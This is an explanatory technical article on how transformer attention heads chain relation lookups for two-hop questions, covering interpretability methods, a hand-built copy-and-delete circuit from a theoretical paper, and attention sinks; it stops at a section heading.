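# How attention heads chain relation lookups to answer multi-hop questions, and where the mechanism fails

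## What a two-hop question demands of a transformer

Answering a multi-hop question requires chaining several facts. "Who is the mother of Ada's spouse?" requires two, that Ada's spouse is Carl and that Carl's mother is Dora. A large language model, a neural network that learns from text to predict the next word, can write these steps down before the answer, which researchers call chain of thought. It can also give "Dora" as its next word, in which case any chaining has to happen inside the network. This unwritten chaining is usually called latent reasoning or implicit reasoning. Models don't always succeed at it, partly because of how they are built. *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of work on multi-step reasoning, describes latent reasoning as a staged process spread over the network's layers, with the number of layers as its main bottleneck.

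### Facts, relations and hops

Research on factual recall usually writes a fact as a triple of subject, relation and answer: (Ada, spouse, Carl), (Carl, mother, Dora). A relation then works as a function from subjects to answers, so that $g_{\text{spouse}}(\text{Ada}) = \text{Carl}$. A two-hop question with subject $s$ and relations $r_1$ and $r_2$ asks for

$$g_{r_2}(g_{r_1}(s)).$$

Each application of a relation is a hop. The answer to the inner hop, here Carl, is called the bridge entity, and it appears in neither the question nor the answer. The order of the relations matters because $g_{\text{spouse}}(g_{\text{mother}}(\text{Ada}))$ is the husband of Ada's mother and does not involve Carl's family.

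*Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) uses this notation for chains of any length $k$, where the input is a subject followed by $k$ relations and the correct output is the composition of the $k$ functions applied to that subject. Its theory also assumes that no two subjects share an answer under the same relation. This roughly holds for spouses but not for mothers, since siblings share one, so the assumption is a simplification even for the Ada example.

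### One forward pass

A transformer, the network design behind most current language models, first cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. (Names often span several tokens. It does no harm here to pretend that "Ada" is one.) Each token becomes a vector, and a stack of layers then updates the vectors. If $x_i^{\ell}$ is the vector at position $i$ after layer $\ell$, then

$$x_i^{\ell} = x_i^{\ell-1} + a_i^{\ell} + m_i^{\ell},$$

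where $a$ is the output of the layer's attention heads and $m$ the output of its MLP, a small feed-forward network. After the last layer an "unembedding" matrix turns the vector at the final position into a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. One run through the stack is a forward pass.

Because layers only add to the vector, *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running sum the residual stream and treats it as a channel through which layers communicate. Whatever a layer writes stays there until another layer writes its negative. The paper reports hints that some heads and MLP neurons remove information this way.

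The MLP works on each position separately, so only attention can move information from "Ada" to a later word. Word order matters because a mask prevents each position from reading positions to its right. In "Ada's spouse's mother is", both relation words come after the name and can receive information about Ada. In "The mother of the spouse of Ada is", they come before it, so their vectors contain nothing about Ada at any layer, and both lookups have to happen at the position of "Ada" or later.

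### What one attention head computes

For each position $i$, a head computes a weighted sum over the positions $j$ that it may read:

$$h_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j, \qquad A_{ij} = \operatorname{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{(W_Q x_i)\cdot(W_K x_j)}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}\right).$$

The weights $A_{ij}$ come from matching a query, $W_Q x_i$, against a key, $W_K x_j$. They are positive, sum to one, and determine which positions the head reads from. The head's output also depends on the value-output matrix, $W_{OV} = W_O W_V$, which applies the same linear map to every vector the head reads. Queries and keys have $d_{\text{head}}$ dimensions, often 64 or 128, while the residual stream of a large model can have tens of thousands, so a head reads from and writes to a small part of the stream.

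Elhage and colleagues point out that, because of this split, a head that raises the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also raise the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". The effect of attending to "keep" is the same whichever word attends to it. Relation lookup has the same limitation. If a head at the token "spouse" puts all its attention on "Ada", it writes $W_{OV}x_{\text{Ada}}$. If it also puts all its attention on "Ada" at the token "mother", it writes the same vector there. The relation can change only how much of Ada's vector the head moves, so one such head cannot return Carl at "spouse" and Ada's mother at "mother".

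One remedy is a separate head for each relation, active only when the question names that relation. Another is to move all of Ada's stored answers at once and leave the choice to a later component. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that either arrangement can answer one-hop questions, with an MLP making the choice in the second. A hand-built circuit can also make the choice with attention alone, by copying every answer and deleting the wrong ones layer by layer.

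### Why the second lookup has to come later

All heads in a layer run in parallel on the previous layer's output. The MLP usually runs after them and can use their output, though in some models, such as GPT-J, it runs alongside them. Within a forward pass, a layer can use what earlier layers wrote but not what later layers write. So a component that turns "Carl" into "Dora" can't help answer the question about Ada unless an earlier component has written Carl into the residual stream, at a position the later one can read.

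The timing problem is worse because layers do not normally share weights. Suppose the fact that Carl's mother is Dora is stored in the weights of layer 10, but the network only computes that Ada's spouse is Carl at layer 20. It then can't use the fact about Carl's mother unless a layer after 20 holds a second copy. Pan and colleagues report evidence that many two-hop failures in pretrained models happen because the first hop resolves too late. Chain of thought removes the problem because, once the model has written "Carl" as a token, the name re-enters at the first layer and every layer is available for the second hop.

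A transformer's depth therefore limits how many hops it can make. Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Perform Two-Hop Reasoning in Context?*, trained a small transformer on chains of facts given in the prompt and found that it used one layer to prepare the facts and then one layer per hop, so $k$ hops would need $k+1$ layers with this method. They cite a proof that a number of layers proportional to $\log k$ is enough for this task, but their model did not learn the method that needs fewer layers, even for two hops.

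A network can also avoid the second lookup. One crude shortcut is to learn a direct link between Ada and Dora, which may happen if the training text often mentions them together. The model can then give the right answer without using Carl. A more systematic way is to store the answers to whole chains in advance. In one construction by Ravfogel and colleagues, the subject's vector holds the answers for every possible sequence of $k$ relations, and each layer discards those that don't match the next relation in the question. This still takes $k$ layers, but they only select among stored answers. The vector must be large, with on the order of $R^k \log N$ dimensions for $R$ relations and $N$ subjects. With twenty relations, each subject has 400 two-hop chains and 8,000 three-hop chains.

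### How heads in different layers combine

When the network chains its lookups through attention, a later head has to read an earlier head's output. Elhage and colleagues classify these cases by where that output enters the later head.

In V-composition, the later head reads the earlier head's output through its value input and moves that information on. The two act as a single "virtual" head, whose value-output matrix is the product $W_{OV}^{(2)}W_{OV}^{(1)}$. If the earlier matrix mapped each person's vector to their spouse's, and the later one mapped each person's vector to their mother's, the product would map Ada's vector directly to that of Dora, her spouse's mother, because multiplying the matrices composes the two functions.

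In Q-composition, an earlier head's output changes a later head's query. Suppose a prompt contains the sentence "Carl's mother is Dora", and an earlier head has written "Carl" at the last position. The later head can then search for Carl, even though the question never named him. In K-composition, the earlier head's output changes the key instead, so the later head can find a token by the information the earlier head wrote at that token's position.

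The shortest working example is the induction head, which works with a second head to complete a pattern already in the prompt. After "Ada Carl … Ada", it predicts "Carl".

1. In an earlier layer, a "previous-token head" at "Carl" attends one step back and writes into Carl's vector a record that "Ada" came just before.
2. In a later layer, the induction head at the second "Ada" sends out a query for tokens with that record. The key at "Carl" matches, and the value-output matrix copies "Carl" forward as the prediction.

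If there is no match, the head attends to the start token and does nothing. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) note in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* that a one-layer model cannot contain this circuit, because the record must be in Carl's vector before the second head computes its keys. The rule does not depend on what the tokens are, and Elhage and colleagues confirmed that induction heads also work on repeated sequences of random tokens. In their two-layer model, K-composition was the kind of composition that mattered. They later flagged a bug in their diagram of composition strengths, but when they removed the effect of V-composition in a separate experiment, they also found that it contributed little. These results do not settle what happens in deeper models, where they expected virtual heads to matter more.

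An induction head performs one hop over facts in the prompt. Guo and colleagues' small model adds a layer to perform two. After the induction step brings the bridge entity to the last position, another head uses it as a query to fetch the end of the chain. This adds Q-composition to the K-composition in the induction step.

### How researchers look for the hops

A model that reaches Dora through Carl gives the same answer as one that memorised the link from Ada to Dora. Researchers have to examine the models' internal vectors to tell them apart, and their tools for doing this have different limitations.

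The logit lens applies the unembedding matrix $W_U$ to a vector $h$ from a middle layer, as if the network ended there, and shows which tokens have high probability under $\operatorname{softmax}(W_U h)$. If "Carl" ranks high at some layer, the vector already points towards Carl in the output's coordinates. We can conclude little from a low rank, because early layers need not use those coordinates. Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024) report in *Patchscopes* that the accuracy of such projections drops substantially in early layers.

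A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to predict some property from the model's vectors, such as who the subject's spouse is. A probe may succeed partly because it can memorise word identities. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes the standard check, a control task that tests how well the probe can predict random labels assigned to words. A probe may also fail when the information is present but in a form that no linear classifier can recover, as *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) points out.

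The more serious problem is that the model may not use the information a probe can decode. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that such information may be left over from earlier processing and that no later layer may use it. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and Sinha (2026) measured this gap for a probe that reads truthfulness from Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, an open model from Google. They split the model's activations into features and found that removing those that mattered to both the probe and the model flipped the output up to 27% of the time, compared with 6% for an equally large set that mattered only to the probe and 1% for random features. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found mismatches in both directions in image models that count objects. Some middle-layer tokens influenced the count although a probe could barely read it from them, while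 some final-layer tokens no longer had any effect although a probe could easily read the count from them.

This concern applies to two-hop questions. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) found in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* that a subject's vector accumulates many of the subject's attributes during a forward pass. A probe might therefore find Carl in the vector at "Ada" in any sentence about her, even a question about where she was born.

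Patchscopes, introduced by Ghandeharioun and colleagues, uses the model itself to decode a vector. The researcher takes a vector from one run, inserts it into a run on a different prompt, such as "Tell me facts about X" with the vector in place of X, and reads what the model writes. This needs no training data and gives richer answers than a list of tokens. But Ghandeharioun and colleagues acknowledge that the layers after the insertion can add information that the vector did not hold. If the output mentions Carl, the first hop may have happened in the original run, or the decoding run may have looked up Ada's spouse.

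Showing that the model uses the bridge entity requires an intervention. Activation patching replaces a vector in one run with the corresponding vector from another and records how the output changes. Suppose that in a second family, Bea's spouse is Ivan and Ivan's mother is Olga. We can save a vector from the run about Bea, insert it into the run about Ada, and check whether the answer changes from Dora to Olga. At an early layer, this change proves only that the patch swapped the subject. A stricter test takes the new vector from a prompt that mentions Ivan but not Bea. If the answer still becomes Olga, a memorised link from Bea to Olga cannot be the cause, and the later layers must be using the bridge entity. Geva and colleagues used a related intervention, attention knockout, which blocks one position from attending to another at chosen layers to test where information travels.

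Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, warn that the direction of the patch matters. Patching a vector from a working run into a failing one tests whether the vector is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while the opposite patch tests whether it is necessary. Restoring one component does nothing if two must both be right, and breaking one does nothing if either is enough. Real models contain such redundancy, in the form of backup heads that take over when a researcher disables the main ones. The choice of measure can also mislead. Researchers often track the difference between two logits, here Dora's and Olga's, and a patch that merely damages the model can change that difference by lowering whichever logit was ahead. A patching result also applies only to the kind of prompt tested, so a bridge entity that drives the answer for spouses and mothers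 may play no part when the question is about the birthplace of a book's author.

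## A hand-built circuit that copies every answer and deletes the wrong ones

Ravfogel and colleagues get round the limits of a head's fixed value-output matrix in their proof of Theorem 4.1, which states that a one-layer transformer can answer every one-hop question about $N$ subjects and $R$ relations if its vectors have on the order of $R \log N$ dimensions. They set every weight by hand and give three designs. In all three, the subject vectors already contain the subject's answers, so the network only has to pick the right one. One design picks it with an MLP, and another uses one head per relation. The third spreads the choice over several layers with two heads each, and these heads delete the wrong answers.

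### The answer stack

The vector of subject $i$ begins with $R$ slots, one for each relation:

$$x_i = \big(\mathbf{v}_{g_1(i)},\ \mathbf{v}_{g_2(i)},\ \dots,\ \mathbf{v}_{g_R(i)},\ \dots\big).$$

Ravfogel and colleagues call these slots the answer stack. In Ada's vector, the slot for "spouse" contains $\mathbf{v}_{\text{Carl}}$, the code for Carl. Each person has one code, which appears in every slot where that person is the answer. If Carl is also Bea's boss, the "boss" slot of Bea's vector also contains $\mathbf{v}_{\text{Carl}}$. The dots at the end stand for a few extra coordinates, which differ between the designs.

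Each code is a list of $6\log N$ entries, all of them $+1$ or $-1$ (logarithms here are to base 2). Lemma H.1 in the paper uses random lists to show that suitable codes exist. The dot product of two lists is the number of places where they agree minus the number where they disagree. For random lists, this averages zero and is rarely far from it. If $k$ random lists have length $6\log k$, Hoeffding's inequality shows that any given pair has a chance of at most $2k^{-12/5}$ of having a dot product larger than $4.5\log k$ in size. There are fewer than $k^2/2$ pairs, so the chance that at least one pair exceeds this limit is at most $k^{-2/5}$. This is below one, so there must be a set of codes in which every pair is within the limit.

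For $N = 4096$, the number of subjects in most of the paper's one-hop experiments, each code has 72 entries, and a random draw succeeds at least 96% of the time. The dot product of Carl's code with itself is 72, and with anyone else's code it is at most 54. If the network ends with $\mathbf{v}_{\text{Carl}}$ at the last position, an unembedding matrix that takes the dot product of this vector with everyone's code gives Carl the highest score. Scaling up all the scores then gives him nearly all the probability.

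The lemma guarantees only that the codes for two different people have a dot product of at most 54 out of 72, which corresponds to an angle of at least about 41 degrees. This is much weaker than near-orthogonality, although people often describe such codes as nearly orthogonal. Typical pairs have much smaller dot products, around 8 or 9, but the proof needs only the gap between 72 and 54. Codes with 72 entries are enough to guarantee that gap, and any scheme would need at least 12 entries to give 4096 people different sign codes.

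A subject's whole stack has $6R\log N$ entries, or 1,152 for 16 relations. The facts are therefore all in the table of subject vectors, not in the weights of the heads or the MLP, so the same weights would give new answers if the table held new facts. Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024), in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, store the facts in the weights instead. Their subject vectors are random and contain no information about the answers, and the attention or MLP matrices act as associative memories, which return a stored output for a matching input. These matrices must grow in proportion to the number of facts.

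Nichani, Lee and Bietti also assume that no answer belongs to two relations, and in that setting a network doesn't need a stack. Ravfogel and colleagues show this with a construction in which Ada's vector contains a code for Ada, the vector for "spouse" contains a code for "spouse", and Carl's vector consists of those two codes side by side. Attention adds the subject's vector to the relation's, which gives Carl's vector directly. The dimension grows only with $\log(NR)$. But if Carl is both Ada's spouse and Bea's boss, his vector would have to equal two different sums. The stack avoids this by giving each relation its own slot.

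The stack also works when subjects share an answer, since siblings simply have the same code in their "mother" slots.

### Selecting a slot with an MLP

In the MLP design, the relation's vector is zero except for one coordinate, which contains the relation's number $j$. Attention at the relation token gives equal weight to the subject and the relation, and the value matrix doubles the average. The result is Ada's full stack followed by $j$.

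The MLP then computes a penalty for each slot $\ell$, $f_\ell(j) = 2|\ell - j|$. The penalty is zero for the slot that the question asks about and at least 2 for all the others. With $[z]_+$ for the larger of $z$ and zero, taken entry by entry, the MLP's output is

$$\sum_{\ell=1}^{R}\Big(\big[\mathbf{v}_{g_\ell(i)} - f_\ell(j)\big]_+ - \big[-\mathbf{v}_{g_\ell(i)} - f_\ell(j)\big]_+\Big).$$

For the right slot, the two terms add up to the code. In any other slot, at least 2 is subtracted from every $+1$ or $-1$ entry, so both brackets are zero. The MLP needs three layers and a number of neurons proportional to $R\log N$.

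### One head per relation

The remaining designs make the choice without an MLP, using the softmax in attention, which is also non-linear. The simpler one has a single layer with $R$ heads.

Here a subject's vector ends with a flag of $+1$. A relation's vector has an empty stack, a flag of $-1$ and a random sign code $\mathbf{u}_j$ with $d_u = 6\log R$ entries. The keys and queries have only one dimension. Each token's key is its flag multiplied by a large number $\beta$, so the subject's key is $+\beta$ and the relation's is $-\beta$. At the token for relation $j'$, the query of the head for relation $j$ is

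$$q = 2\,\mathbf{u}_j\cdot\mathbf{u}_{j'} - \tfrac{7}{4}d_u.$$

If the question names the head's own relation, the dot product is $d_u$ and the query is $d_u/4$. For any other relation, the dot product is at most $\tfrac{3}{4}d_u$ by Lemma H.1, so the query is at most $-d_u/4$. The subject gets the higher attention score when the query is positive, and the relation token does when it is negative. With a large $\beta$, the softmax puts nearly all the attention on the higher-scoring token.

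The head's value matrix reads slot $j$, and its output matrix writes the contents at the start of the relation token's vector. At "spouse", the head for spouses attends to Ada and writes $\mathbf{v}_{\text{Carl}}$. The other heads attend to "spouse" itself, where the stack is empty, and write zero.

This design requires the layer to have a head for every relation the model can look up, even though only one head contributes to any given answer.

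### Two heads per layer

The other attention-only design needs two heads per layer and $1 + \log R$ layers. It gives each relation a binary code $\mathbf{b}(j)$ of $\log R$ signs, so 16 relations need four signs each. Every sequence begins with a start token. The three tokens have the following vectors.

| Token | Answer stack | Relation code | Flag | Start flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | zeros | zeros | 0 | 1 |
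| Subject $i$ | $\mathbf{v}_{g_1(i)}, \dots, \mathbf{v}_{g_R(i)}$ | zeros | +1 | 0 |
| Relation $j$ | zeros | $\mathbf{b}(j)$ | −1 | 0 |

Layer 0 copies the subject's stack to the relation token. Its query and key matrices are zero, so all tokens get the same score and the relation token gives each of the three tokens a weight of one third. The value-output matrix multiplies the stack by 3 and discards the other coordinates. Only the subject, Ada, has anything in its stack, so the layer writes exactly one copy of that stack at the relation token. The residual connection adds this copy to the relation token's existing contents, so the token keeps its code and flags.

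Something similar happens at Ada's own position, where the layer averages over two tokens instead of three and her stack grows to $\tfrac{5}{2}$ of its original size. This is harmless because the later heads at the relation token never read from her position.

The remaining $\log R$ layers are filter layers. Layer $\ell$ compares the $\ell$-th sign of the relation's code with the $\ell$-th sign of each slot's code, and deletes the slots that disagree. Let $P_\ell^+$ be the projector onto the slots whose $\ell$-th sign is $+1$, which is a matrix that keeps those slots and sets everything else to zero. Let $P_\ell^-$ do the same for the slots with sign $-1$. The layer's heads, A and B, have the value-output matrices

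$$W_{OV}^{(\ell,A)} = -P_\ell^-, \qquad W_{OV}^{(\ell,B)} = -P_\ell^+.$$

Suppose the relation's $\ell$-th sign is $+1$. Head A then attends to the relation token itself, reads the vector $h$ there and writes $-P_\ell^- h$. The residual connection adds this to $h$, which gives

$$h - P_\ell^- h = (I - P_\ell^-)\,h,$$

and the slots with sign $-1$ are gone. If the relation's sign is $-1$, head B deletes the other half. Each head can only ever delete one fixed set of slots, so the layer needs both, and the attention pattern decides which of them acts.

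The queries and keys that make this decision have two dimensions. The keys come from the two flags:

$$k_{\text{subject}} = \beta(1,0), \qquad k_{\text{relation}} = \beta(-1,0), \qquad k_{\text{start}} = \beta(0,1).$$

The queries depend on the sign $b_\ell$ of the relation's code:

$$q_A = \tfrac{\beta}{2}\big[(-1,1) + b_\ell(-1,-1)\big], \qquad q_B = \tfrac{\beta}{2}\big[(-1,1) - b_\ell(-1,-1)\big].$$

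For $b_\ell = +1$, the queries are $q_A = \beta(-1,0)$ and $q_B = \beta(0,1)$. For $b_\ell = -1$, they swap. The constant part of each query needs a bias term, which can come from a coordinate that always equals one. When $b_\ell = +1$, the attention scores at the relation token are as follows.

| Head | Subject | Relation | Start | Attends to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $-\beta^2$ | $+\beta^2$ | 0 | relation token (active) |
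| B | 0 | 0 | $+\beta^2$ | start token (silent) |

The paper's text describes the active head's query as aligned with the subject's key, but in its table that key has the lowest score. The table is correct, since the circuit would fail if the query aligned with the subject's key. Ada's position holds $\tfrac{5}{2}$ copies of her stack after layer 0, so a head that read from there would leave $-\tfrac{3}{2}$ of a code in each slot instead of clearing it. Even if the sizes matched, a later layer could subtract from a slot that an earlier layer had already cleared. A head that reads its own position avoids both problems because it subtracts exactly what the slot contains at that moment.

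The start token gives the inactive head a position to attend to. Attention weights must sum to one, so every head must attend to something. In the one-layer design, an inactive head could attend to the relation token, whose stack was empty, but after layer 0 that stack is full. Only the start token's stack is still empty, and it stays empty in every layer because the start token cannot attend to any other position.

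Lemma H.2 proves by induction that the sequence of deletions works. After filter layer $\ell$, slot $r$ at the relation token still contains $\mathbf{v}_{g_r(i)}$ if the codes of $r$ and $j$ agree on their first $\ell$ signs, and contains zeros otherwise.

1. After layer 0, the stack is complete. No signs have come into play, so the claim holds for $\ell = 0$.
2. Assume that it holds after layer $\ell - 1$. The active head in layer $\ell$ clears every slot whose $\ell$-th sign differs from the relation's. It leaves the matching slots alone, and slots that were already empty stay empty.
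3. The silent head writes zero. Neither head changes the relation's code or the flags, so the queries and keys in the next layer work as before.

After $\log R$ filter layers, only slot $j$ is left, because only its code matches $\mathbf{b}(j)$ in every position. A linear map that sums all the slots then returns $\mathbf{v}_{g_j(i)}$, regardless of where it was in the stack.

### Ada's four answers

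With four relations, the circuit has one copying layer and two filter layers. The codes are $(+,+)$ for mother, $(+,-)$ for spouse, $(-,+)$ for boss and $(-,-)$ for teacher. Ada's mother is Ruth, her spouse is Carl, her boss is Hugo and her teacher is Mira. The input is the start token followed by "Ada" and "spouse", and the stack at "spouse" changes as follows.

| Stage | Mother (+,+) | Spouse (+,−) | Boss (−,+) | Teacher (−,−) | Active head |
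|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before layer 0 | empty | empty | empty | empty | – |
| After layer 0 | Ruth | Carl | Hugo | Mira | copying |
| After layer 1 | Ruth | Carl | empty | empty | A |
| After layer 2 | empty | Carl | empty | empty | B |

The first sign of "spouse" is $+$, so head A acts in layer 1 and deletes the slots that begin with $-$. The second sign is $-$, so head B acts in layer 2. Its matrix covers the slots for mother and boss, but layer 1 has already emptied the boss slot, so head B deletes only Ruth's code. For the question about Ada's teacher, head B would act in both layers, deleting Ruth and Carl in layer 1 and Hugo in layer 2.

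If we applied the final map after each layer, we would see the number of leading answers shrink. Ada's four answers would have roughly equal scores after layer 0, Ruth and Carl would be nearly tied after layer 1, and Carl would be well ahead after layer 2.

The relation's code is available from the start, so it may seem that all the filter heads could work at once. But heads in the same layer read the same stack. Head A from layer 1 would subtract Hugo and Mira, and head B from layer 2 would subtract Ruth and Hugo. Hugo's slot would then contain $-\mathbf{v}_{\text{Hugo}}$. In matrix terms, two layers in sequence compute

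$$(I-Q)(I-P) = I - P - Q + QP,$$

while heads in parallel leave out the last term, which corrects for slots that both projectors cover.

With four relations, the mistake is harmless because it lowers Hugo's score and Carl's is still the highest. With 16 relations, however, 11 of the 15 wrong slots would contain unwanted negative copies, one of them three times the original size. These copies overlap at random with the codes of unrelated people. Among 4096 people with 72-entry codes, some would almost certainly score higher than the right answer because of these overlaps.

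### Heads, layers and width

All three designs need a stack of $6R\log N$ entries. They differ in how they select from it.

| | MLP selector | One head per relation | Two heads per layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers | 1 | 1 | $1+\log R$ |
| Heads per layer | 1 | $R$ | 2 |
| Coordinates besides the stack | 1 | $6\log R + 1$ | $\log R + 2$ |
| MLP neurons | about $R\log N$, up to a constant | none | none |
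| Width each head reads | whole stack | one slot | half the stack |

The two-head design uses fewer heads than the one-layer design only when there are more than eight relations. For Ada's four, it uses six heads in three layers, while the one-layer design uses four heads. At eight relations the totals are equal, and at 16 the two-head design uses ten heads instead of 16. With 1,024 relations, it would need 22 heads in 11 layers, compared with 1,024 heads in a single layer.

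The deeper circuit has fewer heads than the one-layer design, but they are larger, so it needs more weights. With 4096 subjects and 16 relations, a head in the one-layer design reads a single slot of 72 entries, while a filter head covers half the stack, or 576 entries. The two heads in layer 0 can split the copying, each taking half the stack. Every layer therefore has value-output matrices for the full stack, and their total width over the whole circuit is $1 + \log R$ times that in the one-layer design.

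Both attention designs still need the stack, which would have 73,728 entries with 1,024 relations and 4,096 subjects. That is more than the residual stream of most models can hold. The theory assumes random facts, which can't be compressed, but real facts have patterns. For example, a person's country of birth follows from their city of birth. A trained model could use these patterns to store the answers in less space, but its slots would then overlap, and a projector could no longer delete one answer without changing the others.

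### Copying and erasing in trained models

The value-output matrices in this circuit resemble some found in trained models. Elhage and colleagues use eigenvalues to identify copying. A positive eigenvalue means that the matrix maps some vector to a positive multiple of itself, so the head strengthens that vector wherever it writes. They applied this test to the map from attended tokens to output scores in a one-layer model, and 10 of the 12 heads appeared to be mainly copying. The layer 0 matrix in the hand-built circuit is an extreme case because it multiplies everything in the stack by 3.

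A filter head has the opposite signature, with eigenvalues of $-1$ for the slots it deletes and zero for everything else. The hints of deletion that Elhage and colleagues reported came partly from heads that have large negative eigenvalues and attend mostly to the current token, as an active filter head does. They thought such heads might delete information only under certain conditions, but did not test this.

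Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, provide more direct evidence of deletion. They studied GELU-4L, a four-layer language model with MLPs that trained on 22 billion tokens of web text and Python code. To measure how much of a head's output $\mathbf{b}$ remains in a later vector $\mathbf{a}$, they used the projection ratio,

$$\mathrm{PR}(\mathbf{a},\mathbf{b}) = \frac{\mathbf{a}\cdot\mathbf{b}}{\lVert\mathbf{b}\rVert^2}.$$

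For one head in the first layer, this ratio stayed close to 1 until the third layer's attention heads, where it fell to 0.12. Six of the eight heads there wrote in the opposite direction to the early head, and together they erased about 91% of its output. Janiak and colleagues then removed the early head's output from the value inputs of these six heads. The ratio after the third layer's attention was then 0.91 instead of 0.12, so most of the deletion depended on the later heads reading the early head's output. A filter head's deletions depend on its value input in the same way.

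The hand-built circuit would produce a different pattern from the one in GELU-4L. In the example with Ada, the projection ratio of layer 0's output would fall from 1 to $\tfrac12$ and then to $\tfrac14$, and the relation would determine which part disappears. The six heads in GELU-4L removed most of one head's output across random samples of text, which looks more like routine clearing of space in the residual stream than a choice between answers. This shows that trained heads can erase, but not that they use erasure to look up relations. The evidence also comes from only one early head in one small model.

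Janiak and colleagues found that erasure can make the results of direct logit attribution misleading. This common method multiplies a component's output by the unembedding matrix and treats the result as the component's contribution to the prediction, ignoring what later layers do to that output. After the words "either on the top or on the", GELU-4L predicted "bottom", and the method indicated that the early head favoured "bottom" over "top". But the head's apparent contribution hardly changed when they fed it unrelated text, so it could not have been using the sentence. In the hand-built circuit, the same method would show layer 0 raising the scores of Ruth, Hugo, Mira and Carl, although the filter layers delete three of the four.

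### What the design assumes

The proof shows that weights exist for this computation, but not that training would find them. Training could not have produced the two-head circuit in the paper's one-hop experiments, because they used a single layer with fixed, uniform attention and an MLP for selection.

The circuit also handles only one relation. When it finishes, the relation token contains Carl's code as an answer, but not the stack of Carl's own answers. A following "mother" token could copy Carl's code but would have none of his answers to filter.

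The circuit is also simplified in that it has no normalisation. Most transformers rescale each vector before an attention layer reads it. A filter head would then subtract a rescaled copy of a slot from the original, and the two would no longer cancel. If the rescaling only divides by the vector's overall size, a fixed correction in each layer would restore the cancellation. This works because every entry in the codes is $+1$ or $-1$ and each filter layer clears exactly half of the remaining slots, so the vector at the relation token has the same size for every question at a given layer. Learned codes would normally vary in size, so a fixed correction would leave part of each wrong answer behind.

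Finally, the deletions are exact only if each head puts all its attention on one token. With any finite $\beta$, the softmax gives every token some weight, so the active head subtracts slightly too little. The silent head also gives the relation token a little weight, so it removes a small part of the right answer.

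## Heads that stay silent by attending to the start token

Each filter layer has one head that should delete nothing. Its attention weights must still sum to one, so at "spouse" it attends to the start token, whose empty stack adds nothing.

Both heads are also silent at Ada's position. Her vector has zeros where a relation's vector has its code, so the two queries that Ravfogel and colleagues define both equal $\tfrac{\beta}{2}(-1,1)$ there. This query gives the start token a score of $+\beta^2/2$ and Ada a score of $-\beta^2/2$, so her stack stays at 2.5 times its original size.

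### What leaks when attention is not exact

$\beta$ sets how sharply the heads attend, and the proof makes it as large as necessary. The effect of a smaller $\beta$ can be calculated from the circuit's matrices. The numbers below come from that calculation, and Ravfogel and colleagues do not report them.

When $\beta^2 = 5$ in the first filter layer and the question is about Ada's spouse, head A is active, with scores of 5 for "spouse", 0 for the start token and −5 for Ada. The softmax turns these into weights of 0.9933, 0.0067 and 0.00005. The slots that head A should clear therefore keep about 0.007 of their size.

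Head B should be silent. Its scores are 5 for the start token and 0 for the other two, so "Ada" and "spouse" each get a weight of 0.0066. Head B covers the slots that should be kept, and it reads 2.5 copies of each code from "Ada" and one from "spouse". It removes $0.0066 \times 3.5 \approx 0.023$ of each slot, leaving about 0.977. Most of this loss comes from Ada's position, where layer 0 enlarged the stack.

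| $\beta^2$ | Slots that should be empty | Slots that should be intact |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.044 | 0.842 |
| 5 | 0.007 | 0.977 |
| 10 | 0.00005 | 0.9998 |

The leak builds up over the layers. With 16 relations and four filter layers at $\beta^2 = 5$, the right slot ends at about 0.91, and no wrong slot exceeds about 0.04 in magnitude. Carl would normally still be the top answer by a wide margin.

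Masking the start token does far more damage. Suppose no token can attend to it in the first filter layer, and everything else stays the same. Head B's two remaining scores are both zero, so it gives "Ada" and "spouse" half its attention each, however large $\beta$ is. It reads $\tfrac12(2.5) + \tfrac12(1) = 1.75$ copies of Carl's code and subtracts them from the single copy at "spouse":

$$\mathbf{v} - 1.75\,\mathbf{v} = -0.75\,\mathbf{v}.$$

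The later layers still clear the wrong slots, but they cannot fix this one. With 72-entry codes, Carl's final score is −54 instead of 72, and the person whose code is most unlike his gets the top score.

### When softmax makes a sink unavoidable

An attention sink is a token that draws much attention but carries little content. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) proves that some tasks force a softmax model to have one. In the task it studies, each sequence has a start token, one trigger token and ordinary tokens with random content. At the trigger, the model must output the average of all the tokens so far except the start token. At every other position, it must output zero.

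The theorem, which is proved by contradiction, applies to a single layer with one head. As the model's worst-case error goes to zero, its attention to the start token must approach 1 at every position except the trigger.

1. Suppose that the head regularly gives some ordinary token a fixed share of its attention at a position where the output should be zero. The value-output matrix must then map that token almost to zero.
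2. This must hold for a whole range of tokens, because their content is random. The range includes two tokens that differ clearly in one content coordinate.
3. Put each of these tokens just before a trigger. The correct averages differ, but the matrix has almost erased both tokens. The head's two outputs can differ only in how much of the trigger's own value they contain, and the proof chooses a coordinate where this cannot make up the difference.

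A filter head has the same conflict. Head B's matrix must act on Ruth's code when the head is active, so it cannot also map that code to zero to silence the head. The head can switch off only by changing where it attends.

Ran-Milo also constructs a model that solves his task with no attention to the start token. It replaces the softmax with a ReLU, which sets negative scores to zero and doesn't force the weights to sum to one. His trained single-layer models matched the theory. At positions other than the trigger, the softmax models put nearly all their attention on the start token, while the ReLU models put almost none on it.

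The theorem is narrower than the paper's title suggests. In this task, every token except the start token has random content, so only the start token can serve as a sink. In the hand-built design with one head per relation, the relation token served as the sink. For models with several layers, Ran-Milo proves only that some layer must have a sink at some position.

### Sinks in language models

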